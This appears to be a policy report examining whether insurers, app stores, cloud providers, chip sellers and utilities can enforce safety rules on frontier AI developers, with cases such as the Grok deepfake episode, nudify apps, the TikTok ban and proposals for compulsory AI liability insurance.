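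Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use one. The broadest wording, from W.R. Berkley, excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could therefore lose cover for a claim merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was used.

Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells up to $50 million. AIUC requires customers to meet its safety standard and undergo outside evaluations every quarter. Munich Re pays when an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level.

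*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type rather than accepting or rejecting them as a whole. It relied mainly on insurers' public descriptions, which may suggest broader coverage than the contracts provide. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries that AI risks are uninsurable are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market is likely to develop.

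Nearly all of this concerns businesses that use AI, such as a hospital that runs a chatbot for patients. The hospital's insurer can ask which model it uses and who checks the answers, but the hospital doesn't know how the developer trained the model or protects its weights. The hospital also has little power to demand better. According to CSIS, even large customers accept contract terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers. Those terms typically limit the developer's liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. AI exclusions may therefore discourage hospitals from using AI without changing how developers build it.

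Insuring the developers themselves would affect their conduct more directly, but they have very little insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a copyright lawsuit, and is paying it out of its own funds.

### Why insurers offer developers so little

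Insurers rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 businesses run the same model and fail together, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion. An insurer that covered the model's developer could face all the resulting claims under a single policy.

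Insurers traditionally use nine criteria to judge whether a risk is insurable. Jia and colleagues found that generative AI does worst on three: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and how much more the customer knows than the insurer. To illustrate the average loss, CSIS cites a chatbot mistake that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and a copyright settlement that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

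The gap in knowledge matters most for safety because insurers can reward only the precautions they can verify. Developers have widened it by releasing some of their most capable models only to vetted users. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this restriction prevents insurers from evaluating those models, leaving them to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

### Would insurers reward the safer developer?

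Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risk in ways that reduce it. Their main evidence is cyber insurance. Companies hid many attacks, so insurers had little data. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed how well safeguards worked in practice, and competition for customers discouraged more intrusive checks. Insurers mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, which gave companies little reason to improve their security. After an attack, some of the lawyers that insurers provided also kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the information helped someone sue.

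Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can do better if governments shape the market. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but completed the research before joining and without its funding. Trout argues that frontier developers have too little reason to be careful without insurance, because they are racing for market share and each would bear the full cost of safety research that also helps its rivals. Insurance could therefore make them safer overall despite moral hazard.

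**Cyber insurance.** Trout emphasizes that cyber insurers have stayed profitable. In 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims. Trout treats anything below 40 percent as a sign of overcharging. The figure shows that insurers charged enough to survive, but not that their customers became safer. If attacks increase, insurers can stay profitable by raising prices, as many did after an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020.

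Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some required safeguards, which is better evidence for Trout's view. Schwarcz and Wolff's point about premiums also matters less if the aim is to slow AI deployment, because a premium based on size still rises as a developer grows, although it rewards smaller deployment rather than better testing.

**Nuclear power.** In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while the official estimate was once in 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure remarkably accurate. About 100 American reactors running for 40 years make 4,000 reactor-years, so the insurers' estimate implies ten serious incidents and the official one implies 0.2. There has been one accident on the scale of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. If only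 accidents that severe count, the insurers' estimate was about ten times too high and the official one about five times too low. Trout's conclusion depends on counting lesser incidents too.

Trout also credits insurers with part of the more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. They probably did help, since they inspect the plants, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects them too, and the overall decline does not show how much each contributed. The comparison with AI is still useful in one respect, because there are few enough frontier developers for a specialist insurer to study each one closely.

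**Workers' compensation.** In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and insurers sent out inspectors and safety engineers. Trout cites a 50 percent fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945, but this is weak evidence of what the insurers achieved, because the decline begins years after most of the laws, and machinery and working practices also changed during the period. Workplace injuries were also common enough for insurers to learn quickly which precautions worked, while they would have no such record for AI catastrophes.

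Studies of pollution insurance come closer to a direct test. The studies Trout reviews suggest that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks made them more careful. This fits Trout's view that insurers work hardest to prevent losses that could ruin them. However, thousands of companies own storage tanks, so insurers can compare many more companies than they could with a handful of AI developers.

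**Mutual insurers.** Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. According to Trout, most of the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, partly because the owners save money when there are fewer accidents. A mutual of AI developers could borrow its members' engineers and pay for safety research that all of them would use.

The insurer would also belong to the companies it was supposed to police. No single developer would control the board, but all the members might prefer lenient standards. Trout acknowledges a version of this problem. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by what is normal in its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping the standard low. Trout would therefore make developers liable for certain catastrophes regardless of fault. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused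 Harms*, objects that broad strict liability would raise insurance costs sharply, because many victims already have health insurance for the same injuries. The objection has less force against Trout's proposal, which is limited to catastrophes.

Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger case about what insurers would do if left alone. Trout largely agrees that the market needs help, and both sides want developers to report more about incidents and safeguards. Outside verification might also help. In June 2026, Connecticut passed a law that will let the state license up to five independent bodies to verify AI systems from July 2027. The scheme is voluntary, but it could give insurers better evidence than a questionnaire.

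### When a company cannot do without insurance

Denying a business insurance can stop it almost completely if its partners require cover. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to deny insurance to tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly every major oil port requires tankers to have this insurance, which pays for oil spills, collisions and injuries. Tankers without proof of cover could not unload, so shipowners stopped accepting Iranian cargoes and the country's exports plummeted, according to CSIS. Bank-enforced sanctions were also hurting Iran, so insurance was not the only cause. The insurers' task was also simple, because they only had to know where the oil came from, not how safely the ship was run.

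AI has no equivalent of those ports, since nobody checks whether a developer is insured against catastrophes before its model goes on sale. Corporate customers often require ordinary liability and cyber insurance, but these policies usually have low limits and exclude many of the worst disasters.

Lenders can have the same effect as ports. The attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism. Major construction projects stalled because bank loans often required that cover. But a bank that finances a data center has more reason to insist on fire insurance for the building than on insurance against harm from a model trained there.

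A developer also has no reason to insure against harm it would never have to pay for. For this reason, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued to California's advisory group on frontier AI that insurance probably won't work without liability. Even a liable developer may go uninsured if it can pay the damages itself, as the largest technology companies can for most accidents that an insurer would cover.

### Making insurance compulsory

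Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout contrasts two ways to write such a law:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
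| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Insurer owned by the developer | Allowed | Barred |
| Result Trout expects | Insurers wait for claims data, and the largest developers insure themselves | One specialist insurer studies and monitors developers |

The narrow mandate looks better for safety because the insurer could lose a great deal on each customer, but it would be expensive. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout expects ordinary insurers would not sell more than about $500 million of cover, so for a larger policy the developers would have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to force insurers to provide cover jointly.

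An insurer that has to accept every developer can't threaten to refuse one. It could still charge a careless developer more or require safeguards, but a rich company might just pay the higher price. If the insurer could refuse, it would in effect be deciding which companies may build frontier models. The law would then need to specify what a developer must do to get cover and how it could appeal a refusal.

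The narrow mandate needs to bar captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive holds money for future claims, but its parent appoints the people who run it, so it is unlikely to demand a safety test that the parent does not want. Captives sometimes buy their own insurance from outside companies. Those companies could ask harder questions, but only about the part of the risk they take on.

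Even $2 billion is small compared with the worst disasters people fear from AI. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. As with fines, the threat of larger damages stops mattering to a company that could not pay them even with insurance, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out. The insurer has no reason to worry about losses above its maximum payout either. The article proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims. Trout expects precautions against a $2 billion accident to also make larger ones less likely, which is plausible when both have the same cause, such as a model escaping a test environment.

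### Government backstops

For some risks, governments have promised to cover losses that private insurers would not. Trout (2024) calls this the government's role as "insurer of last resort". The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave the American government this role for nuclear power, and *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a similar scheme for AI. Under Price-Anderson, the operator's private insurance pays first. If that runs out, all the operators pay into a common pool after the accident, with government backing if the pool runs out too.

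In July 2026 a group including AIUC, several insurance companies and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI outlined an insurance scheme for AI accidents, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Suppose an accident caused $10 billion of damage and ten developers shared the pool equally. Private insurance would pay the first $500 million, and each developer would owe $950 million. Every developer would have a strong reason to care about its rivals' safety, and might support inspections by a common insurer. But the developer that caused the accident would pay no more than the others, so the pool would need to charge riskier members more.

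Terrorism insurance is a less attractive model. Since 2002 the American government has reinsured private insurers against catastrophic terrorist attacks. The July report warned that this program is in practice a subsidy and cited evidence that it has created moral hazard.

Any backstop also needs to define clearly what it covers. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over about $1.4 billion of losses because the insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare an AI backstop but wait for better data on losses before activating it.

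Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for the share of the risk it takes on, based on how dangerous their work is. To set that premium, officials would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which private insurers have been unwilling to do. But officials could attach conditions without knowing the exact odds, for instance by protecting only developers that let inspectors examine their security and safety tests.

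## Can app stores change what a released model does?

An app store can set conditions on an app and remove it, but the model behind the app usually runs on the developer's servers, where the store can't inspect it. Nearly all Americans get their phone apps from stores run by Apple and Google. These stores play no part in training, so they can influence a developer only once it has a product for phone users. Even then, the developer decides whether to change a model to reach those users.

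### What app review covers

To put an app in Apple's store, a developer submits the app's code, a description, answers to questions about its content and, if the app requires a login, a test account. Apple runs automated checks and has an employee try the app. Apple says it finishes 90 percent of reviews within 24 hours. Google's process is similar, and both companies can review an app again later, for instance after complaints.

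A chatbot app does little more than let users type questions and read replies, so the developer can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or remove a filter without submitting a new version of the app. App store reviewers also don't see the training data, the safety tests or the security around the weights.

Reviewers can still learn how a model behaves by using it, provided the bad behavior is common. Suppose a model does something forbidden once in every 1,000 requests. A reviewer who tries 50 requests has a chance of only

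1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5 percent

of seeing it. If the app handles 10 million requests a day, it will happen to users about 10,000 times a day. But if a model grants half of all requests for nude pictures of real people, three attempts will expose it seven times out of eight. App review is therefore much better suited to blatant misbehavior than to rare failures, or to dangerous scientific knowledge that an ordinary reviewer would not know how to test for.

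### Grok and the undressed photographs

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers its chatbot Grok both as a separate app and inside the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request, and many posted the results on X. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, cites an estimate of 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. Some 23,000 of them depicted children.

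On January 9, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, called on Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until X fixed the problem, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). They relied on the stores' own rules. Apple bans "overly sexual or pornographic material" and reserves the right to remove apps that are "just plain creepy", according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*.

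The senators also argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims in court that their stores are safer than direct downloads. They complained in Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* that the companies had been much quicker to remove apps for reporting immigration agents. Apple defends those removals as a safety measure.

Apple and Google said almost nothing in public. Three months later, NBC News obtained a letter in which Apple told the senators what it had done. Apple had found that both X and Grok violated its rules, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. It reviewed new versions and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. Apple rejected the Grok update and warned xAI that it might remove the app, then accepted a later version after further changes,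 according to MacTech (2026). No similar account of Google's dealings with xAI has become public.

xAI changed Grok in stages. X first limited image generation to paying users, which Wyden said only made people "pay for the privilege of producing horrific images", according to 1001RSS's *Senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok*. On January 14, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for paying users too. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes the changes as confusing and says users could easily get around some of them.

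Pressure from Apple probably led to some of the changes to the separate Grok app, because Apple would not approve an update without them. But the evidence comes from Apple's letter to senators who had accused it of ignoring the problem, and the quoted parts do not specify what xAI changed between the two submissions.

The changes on X had other likely causes. CyberScoop reported that European and British regulators were already moving toward investigations when the senators wrote. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another on January 14, the day X announced its broadest restriction. X's first restriction was probably not a response to the senators, since Wyden was already criticizing it on the day they published their letter. X also applied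 its restrictions to people who used it in a web browser, where Apple had no say.

The case shows that a store can get a developer to change a model's behavior when anyone can demonstrate the violation in a minute. Such a change may not last, since xAI could have loosened Grok's filters again without sending Apple a new version. Virginia and Oregon later sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over Grok's images, but they didn't sue the stores.

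### Apps that change after approval

Grok is a general chatbot that people misused, whereas "nudify" apps offer to undress people in photos as a feature. Apple's and Google's app stores both ban nudify apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group, found 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Apple removed 15 apps after the group's next investigation, described in its *Dangerous by Design*. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reported that in July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps.

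In a more systematic test in October, the group created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one account at each. It entered 14 search terms, such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", and tested the first 15 apps from each search on pictures of women who did not exist. The stores blocked the most obvious terms, but the accounts could still reach 135 apps that would undress someone or put them in a pornographic image or video. Parental controls made little difference because the age ratings depend on what developers declare about their apps. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) also found that apps kept working on the test phones after the stores had removed them.

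In November the research group AI Forensics described a network of 444 apps, some of them built to deceive reviewers. One app offered hairstyles and outfits to people who installed it directly from the store. People who came through an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram could see a different web page inside the same app, with tools for making sexual images. Apple said the apps had followed its rules during review and the developers later replaced the web content the apps loaded.

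The figure of 444 overstates how many apps were available at once. AI Forensics found the apps in the settings of related websites, and on September 11 only 27 were available on Google Play and 21 in the App Store, according to *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). Apple removed 19 after the magazine WIRED sent it a list of the web domains involved. Google had already removed most of those on Google Play.

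On November 18 the same three senators wrote to Apple, Google and Meta. In Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), they questioned whether the stores can recognize repeat offenders and "monitor apps after approval". Apple replied that it had removed 28 of the apps in the October study before receiving it, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). Apple therefore finds some violators itself, but it missed many others that a small group found by typing in search terms.

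Federal law does little to fill this gap. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them. But in a letter to Meta, senators point out that the act has not stopped companies from advertising apps that make such images (Senator Ron Wyden, 2026).

In October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment, the company tightened its rules against hidden features and explicitly banned apps that generate intimate images without consent. The new wording gives Apple clearer grounds for removing an app. But Apple would have to keep testing an app after approval, and open it through the same advertisements as its users, to catch any changes.

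### Laws that order a store to act

In April 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result of the violation. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the maximum was

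170 million × $5,000 = $850 billion.

This penalty grows with the size of the app, unlike a fixed fine, and no store could treat $850 billion as a routine business expense.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before it took effect. Apple and Google removed TikTok on time, and TikTok shut itself down. Service returned within a day because TikTok's hosting companies relied on a promise by Donald Trump, who was about to take office, not to enforce the law. Apple and Google didn't restore the app until February 13, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

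The TikTok statute allowed the president one 90-day extension, under certain conditions. Trump suspended enforcement for about a year, until a joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping just under 20 percent. The episode is good evidence that app stores will comply with a law when the penalty is large and simple. But nobody ever paid the penalty, and most people who already had the app could keep using it while it was missing from the stores.

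The president can designate other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. But the law's general definition covers services where users see what other users post, so it probably leaves out ordinary chatbots.

Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, courts decide whether app stores must block a service. If a service keeps breaking the act, Ofcom can ask a judge for a service restriction order, which requires payment companies, advertising firms and search engines to stop supporting it. If that would not be enough to prevent significant harm, the judge can issue an access restriction order, which requires internet providers and app stores to keep people in Britain from reaching the service. The store doesn't have to decide whether anyone broke the law, and the service can argue its case before the judge rules, unless the matter is urgent.

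An order can cover both the website and the app, so users have fewer ways around it than when a single store removes the app. Britain's experience with blocking pirate sites suggests that this breadth matters. The act as passed applies to search services, pornography sites and services where users share content, so it covered Grok on X more clearly than it would cover a stand-alone chatbot.

Chinese app stores have to check AI apps before listing them. Since January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, sound and video) have required stores to verify that such apps have completed their security assessment and registered with the authorities, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Since September 2025, stores have also had to ask each developer whether its app generates content with AI and, if so, check the developer's materials on how it labels that content.

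These duties work because the government has already set up assessments and a register for AI services. A store only has to check that a service has the paperwork, much as a cloud provider might check that a safety regulator has approved a training run. In 2023, shortly before China's rules for generative AI took effect, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store. The checks also help enforce censorship, since China's rules require the output of public chatbots to respect "core socialist values". The American laws on developers don't create an equivalent approval for a store to check.

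### Removing DeepSeek

Several governments have tried to keep the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek off phones because it sends users' data to China. In January 2025 it disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy after the privacy regulator questioned the company. South Korea's regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads that February, but existing users could keep using the app and the website still worked. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

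In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act required both companies to examine the report and decide for themselves what to do about it.

The Korean suspension seems to have changed how DeepSeek handled data, but none of these actions limited what the model would say or do. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so a company can run them on its own machines without using the app or sending anything to China.

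### Checking users' ages

American states have also recently given app stores the job of checking users' ages. Under an Alabama law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, a store must verify the age category of every account holder in the state and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Stores can use commercially available methods or follow rules from the attorney general, who is accepting comments on those rules until January 8, a week after the law takes effect.

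Meta, X and Snap supported the bill, which gives app stores a job that legislators might otherwise have given to social networks. Apple and Google opposed it. Their trade association sued in October to block the law, calling it "a broad censorship regime" (Everett, 2026, *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*). A federal judge had blocked a similar Texas law in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect, and Texas appealed.

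California chose a lighter duty, which also starts in January 2027. When someone sets up an account, the company behind the device's operating system must ask for the user's age or birth date and then send apps the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. It doesn't have to check the answer. Amendments that legislators passed in August 2026 would exempt open-source operating systems (California Legislature, *California Assembly Bill 1856*, 2026).

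Alabama's law affects who gets an app, while California's could also influence how a model behaves. If a developer receives a signal that a user is 12, it can apply stricter filters to that account, although children can enter a false age.

On November 2, 2026, Apple also announced its own rule requiring an 18+ rating for any app with a virtual companion that engages users in "sexual or romantic content", even if romance is only a small part of the app. Developers must declare such features by January 12, 2027. The rule could affect companion services such as Character.AI and Replika, but Apple has not announced their ratings, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026).

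Apple set this condition itself, without a vote by any legislature, and can change it at any time. The condition could still change how a model behaves, because a company that wants teenage customers may prefer to remove the flirting. Apple will learn about most of these features from developers' declarations, which is the same weakness that the nudify apps exploited.

Apple can enforce such rules by removing apps. In November it pulled Talkie, a Chinese companion app with 11 million monthly users, from its store worldwide after reports that Talkie's characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Removal is a serious loss for a companion app that people use mostly on their phones.

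### Ways around the store

A frontier developer would lose much less from removal. Its users could switch to the website, and Android users can install apps from outside Google's store. TikTok offered them a direct download while it was banned from the stores. The developer would still attract fewer new users and find subscriptions harder to sell, so the threat of removal has some influence on a company that depends on consumers.

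A bank that connects a model to its own software through the programming interface never goes through app review, and neither does a programmer who runs an AI agent on a laptop. Both could carry on as before if a store removed the app made by the model's developer. A store also has no influence on a model that its developer uses only internally.

### Stores with products and profits at stake

The stores usually take a commission of 15 to 30 percent on digital sales, so they can earn money from apps that break their rules. The 135 apps in the October study took in $3.9 billion worldwide, which *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) mistakenly gives as Apple's and Google's own revenue. If all of it had passed through the stores at the usual rates, their share would have been roughly $600 million to $1.2 billion. Even that overstates what they earned from nudifying,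 because the apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total and must include popular photo editors that most people use for other things. Apple and Google also sold ads for nudify apps in their search results, as 404 Media reported.

Unlike a cloud provider with one huge customer, Apple could remove almost any single AI app without losing much income. The stores' owners also have AI products of their own, which is a bigger complication. Google makes the chatbot Gemini, and Apple has built OpenAI's ChatGPT into the iPhone. In 2025, X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, accusing Apple of suppressing apps like Grok in its store (Bonk, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*).

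The case was still pending in January 2026, when the senators wanted Apple to remove Grok. Removing it might have looked like another attack on a competitor, which may help explain why Apple preferred private warnings. Apple would have been safer if a court or regulator had ordered the removal, because xAI could not then have accused Apple of choosing the target. In September, the plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple without disclosing terms, but kept those against OpenAI (Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

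## Which of the five could change the outcome in a given case?

The five suppliers do very differently on the four tests for whether a supplier can enforce a rule on a developer.

| | Stage | Can it observe a violation? | Can it set a condition? | Will it refuse service? | Can the developer replace it? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Training and inference | Large training runs, but not safety tests | Yes, throughout the contract | Small customers, yes; its biggest, probably only under orders | Yes, but finding enough chips may take months | Hours |
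| Chip seller | Before training | The buyer and destination, but not the use | At the sale, and for the next order | Yes, while chips are scarce | With difficulty, but chips already delivered keep working | Months |
| Electric utility | Construction, then training and inference | The size of a site | On power supply; on AI only with a new law | Only under orders | Slowly, with its own power plant or another site | Years for a new connection, minutes for a cutoff |
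| Insurer | Any | What the developer discloses or an audit finds | Yes, in the policy | Yes | Rich developers can go without | Usually once a year |
| App store | After release | Blatant misbehavior | Yes | Most apps, yes | Largely, through the web | Days |

Cloud providers are the most effective of the five overall because they can see a large training run and stop it. This ability doesn't help with many other violations, as three hypothetical cases show.

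### An undeclared training run

Suppose a law requires developers to declare any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and a little-known company starts one in secret on 20,000 rented H100s. The run takes almost five months. The cloud provider could notice it within weeks from its records of chip use, but to tell that the run broke the law, it would also have to know that the company hadn't declared it. The regulator could solve this by issuing a receipt for each declaration and telling providers to ask for it.

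The other suppliers would contribute little. The chip seller sold to the cloud provider and may never have heard of the company. The utility would know only that the building uses a lot of power. An insurer would know only what the company chose to reveal, and an app store would have nothing to review yet.

If the provider stopped the job, the company would keep its half-trained model and look for other chips. Switching would take time because large clusters are not interchangeable. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX, xAI's owner, had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites because of network delays and mismatched chips.

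A large, well-known developer could hide the same run much more easily. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If all of that had gone on H100s at $2 an hour, running at 40 percent of capacity, it would have bought

$9.7 billion ÷ $2 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 7 × 10^27 FLOP.

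A run of 10^26 FLOP would have been about 1.4 percent of that total and cost about $140 million. A cloud provider would have no obvious reason to single it out from the developer's other jobs. If the developer owned the data center, the regulator would have to send inspectors, but it could find the site from records of chip sales and power connections.

### A broken promise inside the company

Suppose a well-known developer has promised to let outsiders test each new model before its own staff use it, but skips the test and uses the model to write the company's software. The chip seller, the utility and the app store would notice nothing. The cloud provider would see its chips in heavy use, as usual. An insurer might ask about internal testing when the policy came up for renewal, but if the developer lied, the insurer would probably find out only after an accident.

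The developer's employees are the most likely to notice a violation. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published plans, also protects employees who report certain dangers, so the state could learn of the violation without a supplier's help. But the law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, which is $1 million every 16 minutes.

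A cloud provider could impose a much heavier sanction, but switching off the developer's chips would also cut off hospitals and banks that use its older models. A regulator could instead order providers not to supply chips for the developer's next large training run until outsiders had tested the current model. The developer would probably arrange the test quickly. It might also weaken its promise of outside testing, since SB 53 lets a developer change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

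### A chatbot that does harm after release

If a chatbot makes illegal images, users and journalists will notice within days, as they did with Grok. An app store can then threaten to remove the app, and the developer will probably add a filter or send users to its website.

App stores have less influence over a developer that sells mainly to businesses. Cloud marketplaces, where companies buy AI models through their cloud provider, supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon or Google could therefore hurt Anthropic more by dropping Claude from its marketplace than Apple could by removing the Claude app. Anthropic could sell to the same customers directly, but it would have to persuade each of them to switch.

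Dangerous scientific advice is harder to detect. Someone who gets working instructions for a biological weapon has no reason to complain, so only a company that can read the requests is likely to notice. That company would be the developer, or a cloud provider that hosts the model and has permission to look. An insurer may not hear of the problem until a victim sues. The developer can also fix the problem faster than any supplier.

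### Suppliers with a stake in the developer

A supplier that could act may not want to, because many suppliers also invest in developers or compete with them. These were the main ties in late 2026:

| Developer | Data centers | Chips | Ties to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns them, and also rents from SpaceX | Designs its own | Is a cloud provider, and invests in Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Mostly rents, and has invested in some sites | Mostly other companies'; announced its own design in 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are investors |
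| Anthropic | Rents, and plans its own | Rents | Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Owns them | Mostly Nvidia's | Rents computing to Anthropic and Google |
| Meta | Owns many and rents more | Designs some | Is a large cloud customer |

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that depends on outside suppliers. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company now plans to set up its own data centers. OpenAI already has its own data center unit, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026).

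The suppliers depend on these two developers as well. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, though these totals include some amounts that are upper limits. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity.

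Those contracts make a voluntary refusal risky. AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can end any of the three if the supplier commits a material breach and does not fix it. If Amazon suspended service over a safety concern that neither the contract nor the law recognized, it might lose its claim to the rest of the $110 billion. A legal order to suspend service would greatly reduce that risk.

Investing in a developer makes it even more costly to refuse to supply it. Amazon has put $50 billion into OpenAI for a stake of about 5 percent, according to Lee's *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (2026). If a refusal cut the stake's value to a fifth below what Amazon paid, Amazon would lose $10 billion as well as its profit from OpenAI's fees. Nvidia can afford to turn away ordinary customers while chips are scarce, but it has a reason to keep supplying OpenAI because it agreed to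 invest $30 billion in the company, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

The investors do not necessarily gain control in return. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of its shares that generally has no vote. These partners profit if Anthropic grows but cannot use those shares to vote for more cautious directors.

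A supplier that competes with a developer may be too willing to refuse it service. SpaceX's Grok competes with Claude, which Musk has publicly criticized. But SpaceX gets more than half its revenue from renting computing to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic's contracts alone could be worth up to $120.5 billion, according to *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

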